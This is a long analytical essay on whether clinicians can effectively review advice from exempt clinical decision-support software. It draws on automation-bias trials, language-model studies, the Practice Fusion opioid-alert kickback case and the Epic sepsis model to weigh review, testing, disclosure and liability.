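If a program recommends an antibiotic that is unsafe for a patient with failing kidneys, the physician needs three things to stop the order: time to look at the case before she signs, the result of the kidney test, and enough training to know that the result rules out the drug. It helps if she has her own opinion about the treatment, because otherwise she has nothing to compare the recommendation with. She must also be free to refuse it. If the ordering screen takes one click to accept advice but requires a typed reason to reject it, a tired physician will sometimes accept advice she doubts.

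*A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* lists high workload, complex tasks, time pressure and trust in the system among the conditions that make automation bias more likely. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, states that users defer to software more as its answers become harder to verify.

An independent opinion is probably the easiest of these conditions to lose. The Medical Republic's *Do AI doctors dream of electric patients?* describes a study in which physicians and radiologists received advice on chest X-rays. The researchers concluded that an AI diagnosis led physicians to check whether it was right instead of looking for evidence themselves. A physician checking a suggestion of pneumonia may find a cloudy patch that fits and stop, missing a small tumor.

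Criterion 4, the Cures Act condition on independent review, covers only the information a clinician needs for that review. The FDA's guidance also covers time and training. Neither requires a product to let the clinician form an opinion before it shows its recommendation, or protects a clinician who disagrees with that recommendation.

### How review can make results worse

A reviewer can fail by accepting wrong advice, but also by rejecting right advice. Suppose software errs at rate e, reviewers correct a share c of its errors, and they wrongly overturn a share o of its right answers. The final error rate is then:

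e(1 − c) + (1 − e)o

If software is wrong for 100 of 1,000 patients and reviewers correct 40 of those errors, 60 remain. If the reviewers also overturn 5 percent of the 900 right answers, they add 45 errors. The total is then 105 errors, or 10.5 percent, slightly more than the 100 there would have been without review.

Review improves on the software alone only if reviewers are more than (1 − e)/e times as likely to correct an error as to overturn a right answer, where e is the software's error rate. That threshold is nine times when the software errs 10 percent of the time and 99 times when it errs 1 percent of the time.

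| Software's error rate (e) | Errors corrected (c) | Right answers overturned (o) | Final error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40% | 5% | 10.5% |
| 10% | 80% | 5% | 6.5% |
| 10% | 40% | 1% | 6.9% |
| 30% | 40% | 5% | 21.5% |
| 2% | 40% | 5% | 6.1% |

Reviewers who correct 40 percent of the software's errors and overturn 5 percent of its right answers reduce the error rate by more than a quarter if the software errs 30 percent of the time. If it errs 2 percent of the time, the same reviewers triple the error rate, because nearly all the answers they review are already right.

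Whether the software helps a clinician depends on how often she would be wrong without it. If she would be wrong for 20 percent of these patients, a final error rate of 10.5 percent is a large improvement, even though the software alone would do slightly better. If she would be wrong for only 8 percent, using the software increases her error rate.

The formula gives all errors equal weight. Replacing one suitable antibiotic with a slightly less effective one does the patient little harm, while catching a tenfold overdose may save a life, so a reviewer can raise the error rate and still prevent harm. The three rates also affect one another. A physician who has just seen 200 correct recommendations in a row has less reason to examine the next one closely, so c may fall as the software improves.

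### Diagnoses, cardiograms and prescriptions

Most early research on diagnostic programs measured the accuracy of the programs alone. Friedman, Elstein and Wolf (1999), in *Enhancement of clinicians' diagnostic reasoning by computer-based consultation*, measured the accuracy of the people using them. They had 216 medical students, residents and faculty physicians list possible diagnoses for difficult cases before and after consulting one of two programs that produce such lists. The FDA had devised its human intervention test for this kind of product. The participants' own lists included the correct diagnosis in 39.5 percent of cases before the consultation and 45.4 percent afterwards.

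An average gain like this can hide cases where the advice did harm. *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy* cites a study in which clinicians using a computerized diagnostic system gave up their own correct decisions to follow its wrong advice in 6 percent of cases.

In *Computer Decision Support as a Source of Interpretation Error*, Tsai, Fridsma and Gatti (2003) separated the effects of right and wrong advice. Thirty internal medicine residents read electrocardiograms with and without a computer's interpretation. They identified 55.4 percent of the findings correctly with it and 48.9 percent without it. When the computer was wrong, residents made the same mistake 67.7 percent of the time if they saw its interpretation and 34.6 percent of the time if they did not. The residents would therefore have made roughly half of these mistakes anyway.

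*The effect of erroneous computer interpretation of ECGs on resident decision making* (Southern and Arnsten, 2009) reports an experiment in which 105 residents read the same ECG tracing, some with a wrong computer interpretation. The wrong interpretation did not change how the residents read the tracing, but 30 percent of those who saw it recommended a procedure to restore blood flow to the heart, compared with 10 percent of the others. The experiment used only one tracing, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Still, it suggests that software's conclusion can influence a physician's treatment decisions even when she has reviewed the basis for that conclusion and formed her own opinion of it.

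In ordinary practice, doctors catch some of these errors and miss others. *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter* examined primary care records from one Swedish region, where software had diagnosed one of these two heart rhythm disorders in 988 patients. The diagnosis was wrong for 89 of them. Doctors corrected 53 of the errors, about 60 percent, and missed 36. Twelve patients received blood thinners they did not need.

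Software that interprets electrocardiograms analyzes a signal, so the Cures Act does not exempt it from device regulation. Prescribing advice is closer to what the Act exempts. Goddard reviewed the literature in *Automation bias and prescribing decision support* (2012) and found few experiments designed to measure over-reliance. A review she published with two colleagues that year pooled the available results and estimated that wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26 percent.

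Goddard then ran her own experiment, in which 26 British general practitioners each wrote prescriptions for 20 simulated patients, first alone and then with advice that was right 70 percent of the time. Their accuracy rose from 50.4 to 58.3 percent, but it would have reached 70 percent if they had followed all the advice. They changed a wrong prescription to a right one in 13.1 percent of cases and a right one to a wrong one in 5.2 percent. How often doctors changed their prescriptions tended to vary with their trust in the program and their confidence in their own decisions.

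Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, tested software that warns about unsafe prescriptions, similar to the drug interaction checks that the FDA's 2017 draft treated as non-devices. They recruited 120 Australian medical students in their last two years of study. Each student worked through nine cases, each with one clearly dangerous prescription among several safe ones. In three cases the software gave no alerts, in three it correctly flagged the dangerous drug, and in three it missed the dangerous drug and flagged a safe one.

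| Alerts | Students missed the dangerous drug | Students withheld a safe drug |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 7.4% |
| Correct | 8.3% | 5.3% |
| Incorrect | 77.8% | 64.3% |

The students had most of what a reviewer needs to check the alerts. The system included a standard drug reference, and the alerts linked to it. The researchers had told the students that the alerts were occasionally wrong, and that they should always double-check and trust the reference over the alert. Yet when the alerts were incorrect, the students missed more than three-quarters of the dangerous prescriptions. Interruptions and longer cases made no clear difference, which is some evidence that workload does not explain all over-reliance.

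The figures also show why hospitals want such alerts. Correct alerts cut missed errors by 40.8 percentage points, and incorrect ones added 28.7. If the students kept behaving the same way, alerts would reduce missed errors on average unless the alerts failed in more than about 59 percent of cases. Real alerts may fail on dangerous prescriptions much less often than that, but physicians who see many false alerts may start ignoring the correct ones. Most of the students rated their own knowledge of medicines as only fair, so experienced prescribers might have caught more errors.

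### Image readers and explanations

Some of the largest effects come from software that reads images, which the Cures Act does not exempt. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms in 2023 with suggestions that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, then made 12 of the remaining 40 wrong.

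*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, gives the results by experience. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 percent when it was wrong. Very experienced readers' accuracy fell less, from 82.3 to 45.5 percent. According to the review, these figures do not predict how often radiologists go wrong with a real product, because the system was simulated. The deliberate errors also made up 30 percent of the later suggestions, far more than readers would get from a good product.

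Eye tracking offers one explanation for why clinicians miss wrong advice. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports an experiment in which AI failed to flag some cancers. The median reader's sensitivity, the share of cancers detected, fell from 71 to 39 percent. Readers looked at those cancers less often and for less time. They had barely looked at the evidence, rather than weighing it and wrongly agreeing with the software. At the FDA's 1996 workshop, Paul Krieger had warned of this kind of complacency among people reading Pap smears.

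Explanations should reduce over-reliance if it comes mainly from not knowing how the software reached its answer. *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (Jabbour and colleagues, 2023) tested this with hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 states. According to The Hospitalist, each clinician assessed nine written cases of acute respiratory failure and judged whether the patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see AI predictions with explanations and 231 to see predictions alone. Some predictions came from models the researchers had deliberately biased.

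Standard predictions with explanations raised accuracy by 4.4 percentage points over the clinicians' baseline. Biased predictions lowered it by 11.3 points, and explanations did not reverse the loss. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the explanations highlighted irrelevant features the biased models had used, such as low bone density in patients over 80. These were obvious clues, and a clinician who understood them had good grounds to reject the prediction.

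This is strong evidence against assuming that an explanation makes review effective, but weaker evidence about exempt software, because the explanations marked regions of an X-ray. A highlighted bone shows where a model found its information but not why that information should matter. A physician can check advice much more easily when the program displays the guideline and the patient's kidney result. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* concludes more generally that visual or written reasons do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice.

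### Language models with deliberate errors

With language models, research returned to advice given as text, and in the first large trials the main problem was that physicians failed to benefit from a good model. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) randomly assigned 50 physicians to use their usual resources with or without GPT-4. Access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve their diagnostic reasoning, although the model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarizes a later trial on treatment decisions, in which physicians with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it but took longer and did not outperform the model alone.

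Unlike these trials, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) directly tested what physicians do when a model misleads them. The researchers recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half the physicians received the original recommendations. The other half received a version in which the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

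Physicians given the original recommendations scored 84.9 percent on diagnostic reasoning, and those given some altered ones scored 73.3 percent. Their leading diagnosis was right in 90.5 percent and 76.1 percent of cases, respectively. Since half of the second group's recommendations were still good, these averages understate the effect of each bad one. If that group did as well as the first on its three unaltered cases, its leading diagnosis was right in about 62 percent of the altered ones.

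By that estimate, the physicians often overcame the errors. They had more than 12 minutes per case and could consult other references, advantages that many physicians lack. The trial had no group without the model and no group without the training, so it does not show whether physicians would have done better unaided or whether the training helped.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested a design much closer to what Criterion 4 requires. Its system, CORA, searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites passages to support its answer. In the study, 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries first answered 16 multiple-choice questions each on their own. They then saw CORA's answer and its sources, judged whether each source supported the answer, and could change their own answer.

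The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. They corrected 110 of their wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. The citations helped indicate whether CORA was right. It was right on 92.9 percent of the questions where most of the reviewing physicians judged that a source supported its answer, and on 65.8 percent of the others.

But physicians abandoned a right answer more often when a source seemed to support CORA's wrong one. Among decisions where the physician started with the right answer and CORA was wrong, physicians kept the right answer in 23 of 25 when none of CORA's sources seemed to them to support its answer, and in only eight of 23 when a source did. The numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign support at random, so physicians whom CORA had already persuaded may have been more inclined to see support in its sources. Even so, a reviewer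 who opens a source may misread it, or the source may be relevant without justifying the answer for her patient.

The study's counts can also be used to test the error formula. They imply that CORA was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions, or 12.5 percent. Physicians ended with the right answer in 31 of those 92, so c was about 34 percent. They ended with a wrong answer in 67 of the 644 decisions where CORA was right, so o was about 10 percent. At this error rate, review improves on the software only if c is more than seven times as large as o, and it was about three times as large. The physicians had all committed to an answer before they saw CORA's, so a lack of independent judgment cannot explain the whole result.

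Physicians also reject good advice in fuller consultations. In *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), 101 American generalist physicians wrote management plans for cases based on real questions that primary care doctors sent to specialists. Each physician handled two cases with conventional resources, two with GPT-5.4 available, and two with any tools they liked. Access to AI improved their plans, but the plans still scored below those of leading models working alone.

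The chat records showed that physicians often left out appropriate steps that GPT-5.4 had suggested. If they had added all of its recommendations to their own plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than either their own plans or the model's advice in those chats. The scoring probably exaggerates the loss somewhat, because it could penalize a physician for not writing down routine counseling that she would give anyway. But leaving out a necessary test can harm a patient. Omissions accounted for more than 80 percent of the severe errors across the AI systems that Wu and colleagues tested. A physician who reads only what the software recommends may have trouble noticing what it left out.

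Most randomized trials of language models have used written cases, as *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* points out. This format can make clinicians seem better or worse at catching wrong advice than they are in practice. Participants know they will be graded, so they may check more carefully than they would at the end of a shift. But they cannot examine the patient or ask her another question, which is how a physician in a clinic might discover that the advice is wrong.

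### When physicians improve on the advice

Other recent trials are more favorable to human review. *AI Consilium* describes 2026 meta-analyses in which clinicians using language models outperformed clinicians alone on several measures of diagnosis, though many of the underlying studies carry a substantial risk of bias. In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026), nine primary care physicians followed 50.5 percent of the relevant guideline recommendations on their own and 70.0 percent after reviewing AI advice. They did not accept all of the advice, and one rejected a suggestion to start a thyroid hormone before a second test had confirmed the diagnosis. Nine physicians are too few to establish how reliably doctors filter advice, but the result shows that doctors can accept useful suggestions and still reject bad ones.

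The order in which people and software give their opinions may matter. In a 2026 paper, *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested a system in which a clinician and a language model each assess a case and the model then describes where they agree and disagree. Some of the 70 clinicians gave their opinion first, and others saw the model's first. Accuracy was 85 and 82 percent for the two arrangements, compared with 75 percent with traditional resources.

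The researchers had instructed the model to reason independently, but it did not always do so. The Brighter Side's *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds* reports that, in a sample of 58 cases, the model's output included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses 48 percent of the time when the clinician went first and 3 percent when the model did. If the clinician answers first, the model can't influence her initial judgment, but showing her answer to the model makes its agreement less useful as a check. A better design would collect both opinions before either side sees the other's.

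The clearest example of physicians overcoming bad advice comes from the treatment of sepsis. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) first tested an AI system that recommends fluids and drugs to raise blood pressure on the records of 6,928 patients. Overall, its recommendations appeared better than the original clinicians' decisions. The advantage disappeared in some groups of complex cases, which a hospital could not have known from the overall result. In those groups, the recommendations looked somewhat worse than the clinicians' choices, though that difference could have been chance.

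The researchers then gave 228 American critical care physicians up to six complex written cases. Five experts had rated every possible treatment beforehand. Each physician decided one case unaided and the rest with advice in one of three forms: a single recommended treatment, two or three options to consider, or one to three options to avoid. Physicians who always followed the single recommendation would have chosen an optimal treatment 31.8 percent of the time. Those who received it chose an optimal treatment 56.3 percent of the time, compared with 47.1 percent for unaided decisions.

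Many physicians adjusted the recommendation instead of accepting or rejecting it. The possible treatments formed a grid, with the amount of fluid on one axis and the amount of the blood pressure drugs on the other. Compared with unaided colleagues, physicians who saw the advice were less likely to choose a treatment one step away from the recommended one when the advice was good, and tended to choose one more often when it was poor. In the poor-advice cases, these neighboring treatments were usually better than the recommended one. A few physicians wrote that the advice had made them think harder about the patient. There was still some over-reliance, because the group chose the exact recommended treatment more often than unaided physicians did, and the increase was not clearly smaller when the advice was poor.

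The result fits poorly with the FDA's 2022 argument that people accept a single answer more readily than a list. Physicians who saw options to consider chose an optimal treatment 47.9 percent of the time, about the same as unaided physicians, and were no better at telling good options from bad. Some found the conflicting suggestions frustrating. The trial gives a reason to doubt that adding options to a screen makes physicians exercise more judgment, but it does not show that single answers are safer, because the difference between the single recommendation and the list could have been chance. Physicians who saw options to avoid chose an optimal treatment 42.9 percent of the time, and the only significant difference among the three forms was between this one and the single recommendation.

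The system would be a poor candidate for the exemption because the FDA excludes software for time-critical decisions. The experiment is still useful because, like Goddard's and Chanda's, it allows a comparison of the software alone, the physicians alone and the two together.

| Experiment | Software alone wrong | Clinicians alone wrong | Clinicians with software wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goddard, prescribing | 30.0% | 49.6% | 41.7% |
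| Chanda and colleagues, dermatology questions | 12.5% | 29.2% | 17.4% |
| Sivaraman and colleagues, complex sepsis, single recommendation | 68.2% | 52.9% | 43.7% |

For sepsis, "wrong" means any treatment that the experts did not rate as optimal, so the error rates are not comparable across experiments. Comparisons within each experiment are more informative. In the prescribing and dermatology experiments, the software was more accurate than the clinicians, and clinicians who reviewed its advice made more errors than they would have made by always following it. In the sepsis experiment, the software was less accurate than the physicians, and physicians using it did better than either alone, though their advantage over unaided physicians could have been due to chance. Clinicians therefore seem most useful as a check on software that is less accurate than they are. Three experiments are too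 few to establish a rule, but the error formula predicts the same pattern.

According to epocrates, Ezekiel Emanuel and colleagues argued in JAMA in August 2026 that AI alone may soon provide better care than physicians working with AI on five cognitive medical tasks. Goh's and Wu's trials give this some support, because in both a model alone outscored physicians who had access to one. But average scores are a poor guide to rare, serious mistakes. The best system Wu and colleagues tested still made potentially severe errors in 2.9 percent of cases. Clinician review might still be worthwhile if it lowered the average score slightly but caught most of the severe errors. Most of these experiments were too small to show whether it does.

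### Whether clinicians lose the skill to check

A clinician can review software's advice only as long as she can do some of the work herself. If she relies on the software for years, she may lose that ability, and c would fall even if the software and the time available stayed the same.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, where AI marks possible polyps on the video as the doctor examines the bowel. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared examinations done without AI before and after several centers introduced it. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4 percent of the earlier examinations and 22.4 percent of the later ones.

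Critics objected that the study covered only 19 doctors and that the patients in the before and after groups differed in ways that affect detection. The number of adenomas per examination and the detection of advanced growths also did not fall significantly, though both would be expected to fall if the doctors had become less skilled. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) also notes that a before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effects of exposure to AI from those of other changes over the same period.

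Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed the same 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before the doctors had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. They measured how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters, adjusting for differences among patients.

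The seven less experienced doctors found such polyps in 31.9 percent of examinations before they had AI, 39.5 percent while they used it and 36.3 percent after they lost it. Once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, the first and last figures did not differ significantly. For the six experienced doctors, the figures were 28.3, 26.7 and 27.2 percent. Pedersen and colleagues detected neither a loss of skill nor any lasting improvement.

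This is better evidence than the earlier comparison, but it does not rule out a moderate loss. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval extends to a fall from 28.3 percent to about 23 percent, nearly as large as the fall Budzyń and colleagues reported. Three of the less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. Most of the doctors used AI for only about 100 to 300 procedures, whereas a physician might consult a language model every working day for a decade.

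Both colonoscopy studies concern image readers, and the skill of spotting a polyp on video may fade at a different rate from the skill of choosing an antibiotic. A physician who accepts a program's drug advice still has to know the patient's history and follow the results of treatment, so she may keep some practice. A new doctor who has always had the program may never learn to choose the drug without it, and researchers could not compare her performance before and after she started using AI.

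## What protects patients when software is exempt

The FDA does not review exempt software for mistakes before clinicians use it, and if a clinician misses one, device law does not require the maker to report the harm. But prosecutors can still pursue fraud, hospitals can test the software they buy, federal rules cover health-record software, and injured patients can sue. The most severe test of these protections was a case involving a menu of pain treatments shown on a doctor's screen.

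### The pain alerts in Practice Fusion's software

Practice Fusion, a San Francisco company, gave doctors its electronic records software for free and earned money from drug companies, partly by building sponsored alerts. The Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts* (2020), which the company admitted was true, describes one of these deals from the first talks to the results. It calls the customer "Pharma Co. X", but an FBI official quoted in the Department of Justice's *Former Practice Fusion Sales Executive Pleads Guilty* named Purdue Pharma, the maker of OxyContin.

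In 2013 Purdue and Practice Fusion discussed software that would screen patients for the risk of opioid abuse, but dropped the idea. By March 2015 Purdue was worried that doctors were prescribing lower doses, and Practice Fusion offered an alert that could "influence provider behavior". A Practice Fusion employee estimated that the alert would bring Purdue 2,777 more patients and between $8.5 million and $11.3 million in opioid revenue. He told colleagues to leave the expected return out of the written proposal and explain it to the client in person. Purdue paid $959,700 from its marketing budgets. The contract required the project to follow national guidelines and not to encourage the use of Purdue's products.

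The program went live in July 2016 with three alerts. The first encouraged the doctor to record the patient's pain on a scale from zero to ten. The second suggested a longer questionnaire if the patient had chronic pain or had scored four or more at least twice in three months. The third told the doctor to write a follow-up plan and offered a menu of treatments, including physical therapy, acetaminophen, surgery and referral to a pain specialist. The menu also listed "Opioid Therapy", in short-acting and extended-release forms. Purdue's marketers had asked for the extended-release form to be included, which was the kind Purdue sold.

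Purdue's leading product was labeled only for severe, constant pain that other treatments could not control. Four months before the alert launched, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) issued a guideline advising doctors to prefer other treatments for chronic pain and to consider opioids only if the expected benefits outweighed the risks. It also advised doctors who prescribed opioids to start with immediate-release forms at the lowest effective dose. The people who designed the alert at both companies read the guideline but left out its advice. Their menu presented extended-release opioids and physical therapy as equal options, even for patients who had never taken an opioid.

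In December 2016 Practice Fusion told Purdue that the alerts had appeared during 21 million visits, involving 97,000 clinicians, and that prescriptions were shifting toward extended-release opioids. It also reported that only 39 percent of patients on these drugs had less pain afterwards, the lowest share for any treatment it compared. A Purdue lawyer considered pausing the program, but it ran until spring 2019, by which time the alerts had appeared about 230 million times.

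The number of extra prescriptions is less certain. Practice Fusion admitted that clinicians who received the alerts prescribed extended-release opioids at a higher rate than those who did not. In its criminal charge, the Department of Justice (2020) put the increase at "tens of thousands" of prescriptions, but the company's admitted facts do not include this figure. Neither document explains how similar the two groups were. If the clinicians who received alerts also saw more patients in pain, they would have prescribed more opioids even without the alerts.

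### What the doctors could see

The menu had several features that the exemption relies on. A licensed professional read it, usually with time to think, and it listed several options, a format the FDA came to prefer over a single answer in 2022. It probably would not have met Criterion 4, because it gave no reasons for its entries. But the companies could easily have added a link to the journal article they took most of the list from. A doctor who opened the article would have learned that it was not meant to teach doctors how to treat chronic pain, and that it called the benefits of opioids for such pain "much more questionable" than for acute pain.

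So a careful review of the sources would have helped, but it would not have told her that a drug company's marketing department had paid for the alert. The disclosures that the FDA recommends under Criterion 4 do not include who paid for the software. She would also have had trouble catching an error on the screen, because extended-release opioids suit some patients and the menu did not tell her to choose them. The effect was a small shift in prescribing over millions of visits, and only the two companies had the data to see it. They presented a poster at a public symposium reporting that the share of care plans with opioid therapy had fallen from 33.1 to 20.2 percent, but they did not include an analysis of actual prescriptions.

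Investigators found the opioid scheme at Practice Fusion because of an unrelated death. According to Seven Days, a Vermont newspaper, Annette Monachelli died of a brain hemorrhage in 2013, and her husband sued her doctor for not getting her a brain scan. Records showed that the doctor had ordered one but nobody had carried it out. The clinic had federal liability protection, so a federal lawyer, Owen Foster, defended it, and he began to investigate its records software, made by eClinicalWorks. The company settled for $155 million without admitting wrongdoing. Foster's office then used what it had learned to investigate other vendors, eventually including Practice Fusion. His colleagues acknowledged that they might not have found the scheme otherwise. Seven Days mentions no doctor who reported the alert.

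Practice Fusion told the government several times while under investigation that it had found nothing troubling, according to the Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2020). It began cooperating only when prosecutors said they were ready to bring charges. The company agreed to pay $145 million in a settlement that also covered allegations about thirteen other sponsored alerts. The Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million* says that an outside body had to approve any sponsored alert before the company could use it again.

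Practice Fusion's crime was taking a kickback. If a well-meaning designer had overlooked the CDC guideline and written the same menu, doctors would have seen the same options, but prosecutors would have had no kickback to charge. Prictor (2022), in *Clinical Software and Bad Decisions*, objects that light regulation of such software leaves individual clinicians to spot inappropriate recommendations. Writing about Australia, she proposes that drug companies disclose their payments to software vendors, as they already do for payments to health care providers. Disclosure would be cheap, and it would have given Practice Fusion's users the most useful fact they lacked, which was that a drug company had paid the vendor.

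### The Epic sepsis model

Software can also mislead clinicians for years without any fraud. In 2018, Epic Systems, whose records software is in hospitals across the United States, released a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals installed it. The model updates its risk score every 15 minutes, and each hospital chooses the score that triggers an alert to staff.

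Researchers often grade such a model by its AUC, the chance that it gives a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis a higher score than one who does not. Random guessing would score 0.5. Epic's fact sheet gave figures from 0.76 to 0.83. Researchers in Michigan tested the model on nearly 40,000 hospitalizations and got 0.63, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*. The model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis and raised frequent false alarms.

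Part of the problem was Epic's definition of sepsis. MedCity News (2021) reported that the company used billing codes to identify cases and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened. The model had therefore learned, in part, to recognize patients whom doctors were already treating. In a later study, researchers used only data recorded before patients received treatment or tests, and the model did no better than chance (University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection*). A physician who orders antibiotics and then sees the score rise may think the software has confirmed her suspicion, when the score may have risen only because of her order.

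Epic disputed the 2021 findings, replying that the model would probably have found 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed (Jercich, *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*). It also pointed to a Colorado study in which the model beat the hospital system's existing warning score, and said that administrators could see the model's full formula and inputs. One of the Michigan researchers agreed that Epic's own analysis was not wrong and attributed the dispute to different definitions of sepsis (University of Michigan, *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*). Both sides may have been right about their own data. Outside tests of the model have produced AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 (*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*), so a hospital could not tell from others' results how well the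 model would work there.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which each hospital can adjust using data from its own past patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) followed 227,091 emergency visits and hospital stays at four health systems that had adjusted the model this way. The new version's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and the old version's from 0.65 to 0.84. To compare the sites, they found the cutoff score at each one that would catch 60 percent of sepsis cases.

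| Health system | AUC, version 2 | Score that catches 60% of cases | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Alerts per case within 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 35 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 26 |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 22 |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 21 |

If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught far fewer than 60 percent of its cases. With its own threshold, its staff would have to deal with 35 alerts to find one patient who would develop sepsis in the next 12 hours. The correct alerts typically came between 1.4 and 7.1 hours before clinicians placed orders indicating they suspected sepsis. Wong and colleagues did not measure whether the alerts saved lives. They report that more than 100 health care organizations were still using the old version in August 2025.

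The sepsis model is a poor example of legally exempt software, because it gives a risk score for urgent decisions based on a stream of measurements, and the FDA has classed such software as a device since 2022. The earlier drafts of the guidance would probably have done the same, because a nurse or physician at the bedside could not reproduce the score. But the guidance is not binding, and Wong and colleagues mention no FDA review of either version of the model. They and other outside researchers checked the model after hospitals had installed it, and an exempt program would depend on the same kind of volunteer work.

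### Reports, hospital tests and disclosure

Clinicians and patients can voluntarily report harm from any software to the FDA. Seven Days cites an investigation by Kaiser Health News and Fortune that found thousands of reports of deaths, injuries and near misses connected with records software, held largely unseen in separate government-funded and private collections. Better coordination among these collections would help with malfunctions such as the missing brain scan, which left an order without a result. Bad advice leaves less evidence. If a program recommends the wrong drug and a doctor agrees, the record shows only that she prescribed it. She may never find out that the advice was wrong, and if she does, she has to disclose her own mistake to report it.

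Hospitals are better placed to look for errors because they have the patients' records. But Wong and colleagues, citing a 2025 study of American hospitals, write that health systems commonly install sepsis tools without testing them on their own patients. AMIA (2026), an association of medical informatics specialists, lists weak governance among the main barriers to using AI in clinical care. The Michigan tests came from a university whose researchers could publish the results. The 1997 plan for local committees assumed that somebody would do this work, but a small rural hospital may have nobody to do it.

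Sepsis prediction is also one of the easier functions to test, because the patient's record eventually shows whether they had sepsis. To test a program that chooses among three suitable antibiotics, a hospital would have to pay specialists to judge a sample of its recommendations, because the record doesn't show which drug it should have recommended. Test results can also become outdated. Piatek's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* describes a jump in Epic's sepsis alerts at the start of the pandemic, even though the hospitals had fewer patients.

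Federal certification of electronic records software gives hospitals some help. Under a rule known as HTI-1, developers who want certification have to give users information about the predictive algorithms they supply. *Clinical Domain*, a guide for academic medical centers, counts this among the requirements that give principles of good governance "regulatory teeth". The requirement may not last, because in December 2025 the Department of Health and Human Services proposed removing it as part of a wider reduction in certification rules. The requirement also does little about programs that a clinic buys separately from its records system.

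Certification also depends partly on the vendor's honesty. The Department of Justice alleged that Practice Fusion obtained its certificates by hiding from the certifying body that some versions of its software could not export patients' data as the rules required. A vendor could also misstate how it tested an algorithm, which is harder for an outsider to check than whether an export feature works.

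### Lawsuits

A patient who sues a clinician for malpractice generally has to show that the clinician's care fell below the accepted standard. Following a program's advice is not a complete defense, especially if the program was exempt because the clinician could review that advice. Monachelli's husband sued the doctor, not the software company, and the case settled in 2015 before anyone had established whether the software had lost the order.

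The patient could sue the maker instead, but would have to prove that the program was defective and that the defect caused the injury. The maker can argue that a professional considered the advice and chose to follow it. This defense gets stronger the better the program explains its advice, so meeting Criterion 4 may protect the company as well as the patient. But the Supreme Court ruled in 2008 that premarket approval blocks many state lawsuits over a device, and an exempt program has no such approval.

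Much of this law is unsettled. ArentFox Schiff's *Beyond the Algorithm* lists liability for harm from adaptive algorithms among the open questions, and the AAMC, which represents academic hospitals, told the government that liability concerns discourage these hospitals from using AI. Sotos hoped in 1995 that the fear of lawsuits would make companies test their software. That fear can work only if the patient's lawyer finds out what the software did. A patient who became addicted to OxyContin in 2017 had no way of knowing that an alert had appeared before her doctor wrote the prescription.

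### Registration, testing and monitoring

Exempt software is not a device, so the FDA would generally need a new law to impose duties on its makers. The least demanding proposal is registration. A maker would give its name, describe the program and its intended users, and state why the program meets the four criteria. The FDA would then know what is on sale and whom to contact when several hospitals report the same problem. Each form would take little work, but a hospital that writes dozens of small programs would have to file dozens of them and keep them current. Registration would also not show whether a program works well, and some buyers might mistake it for approval.

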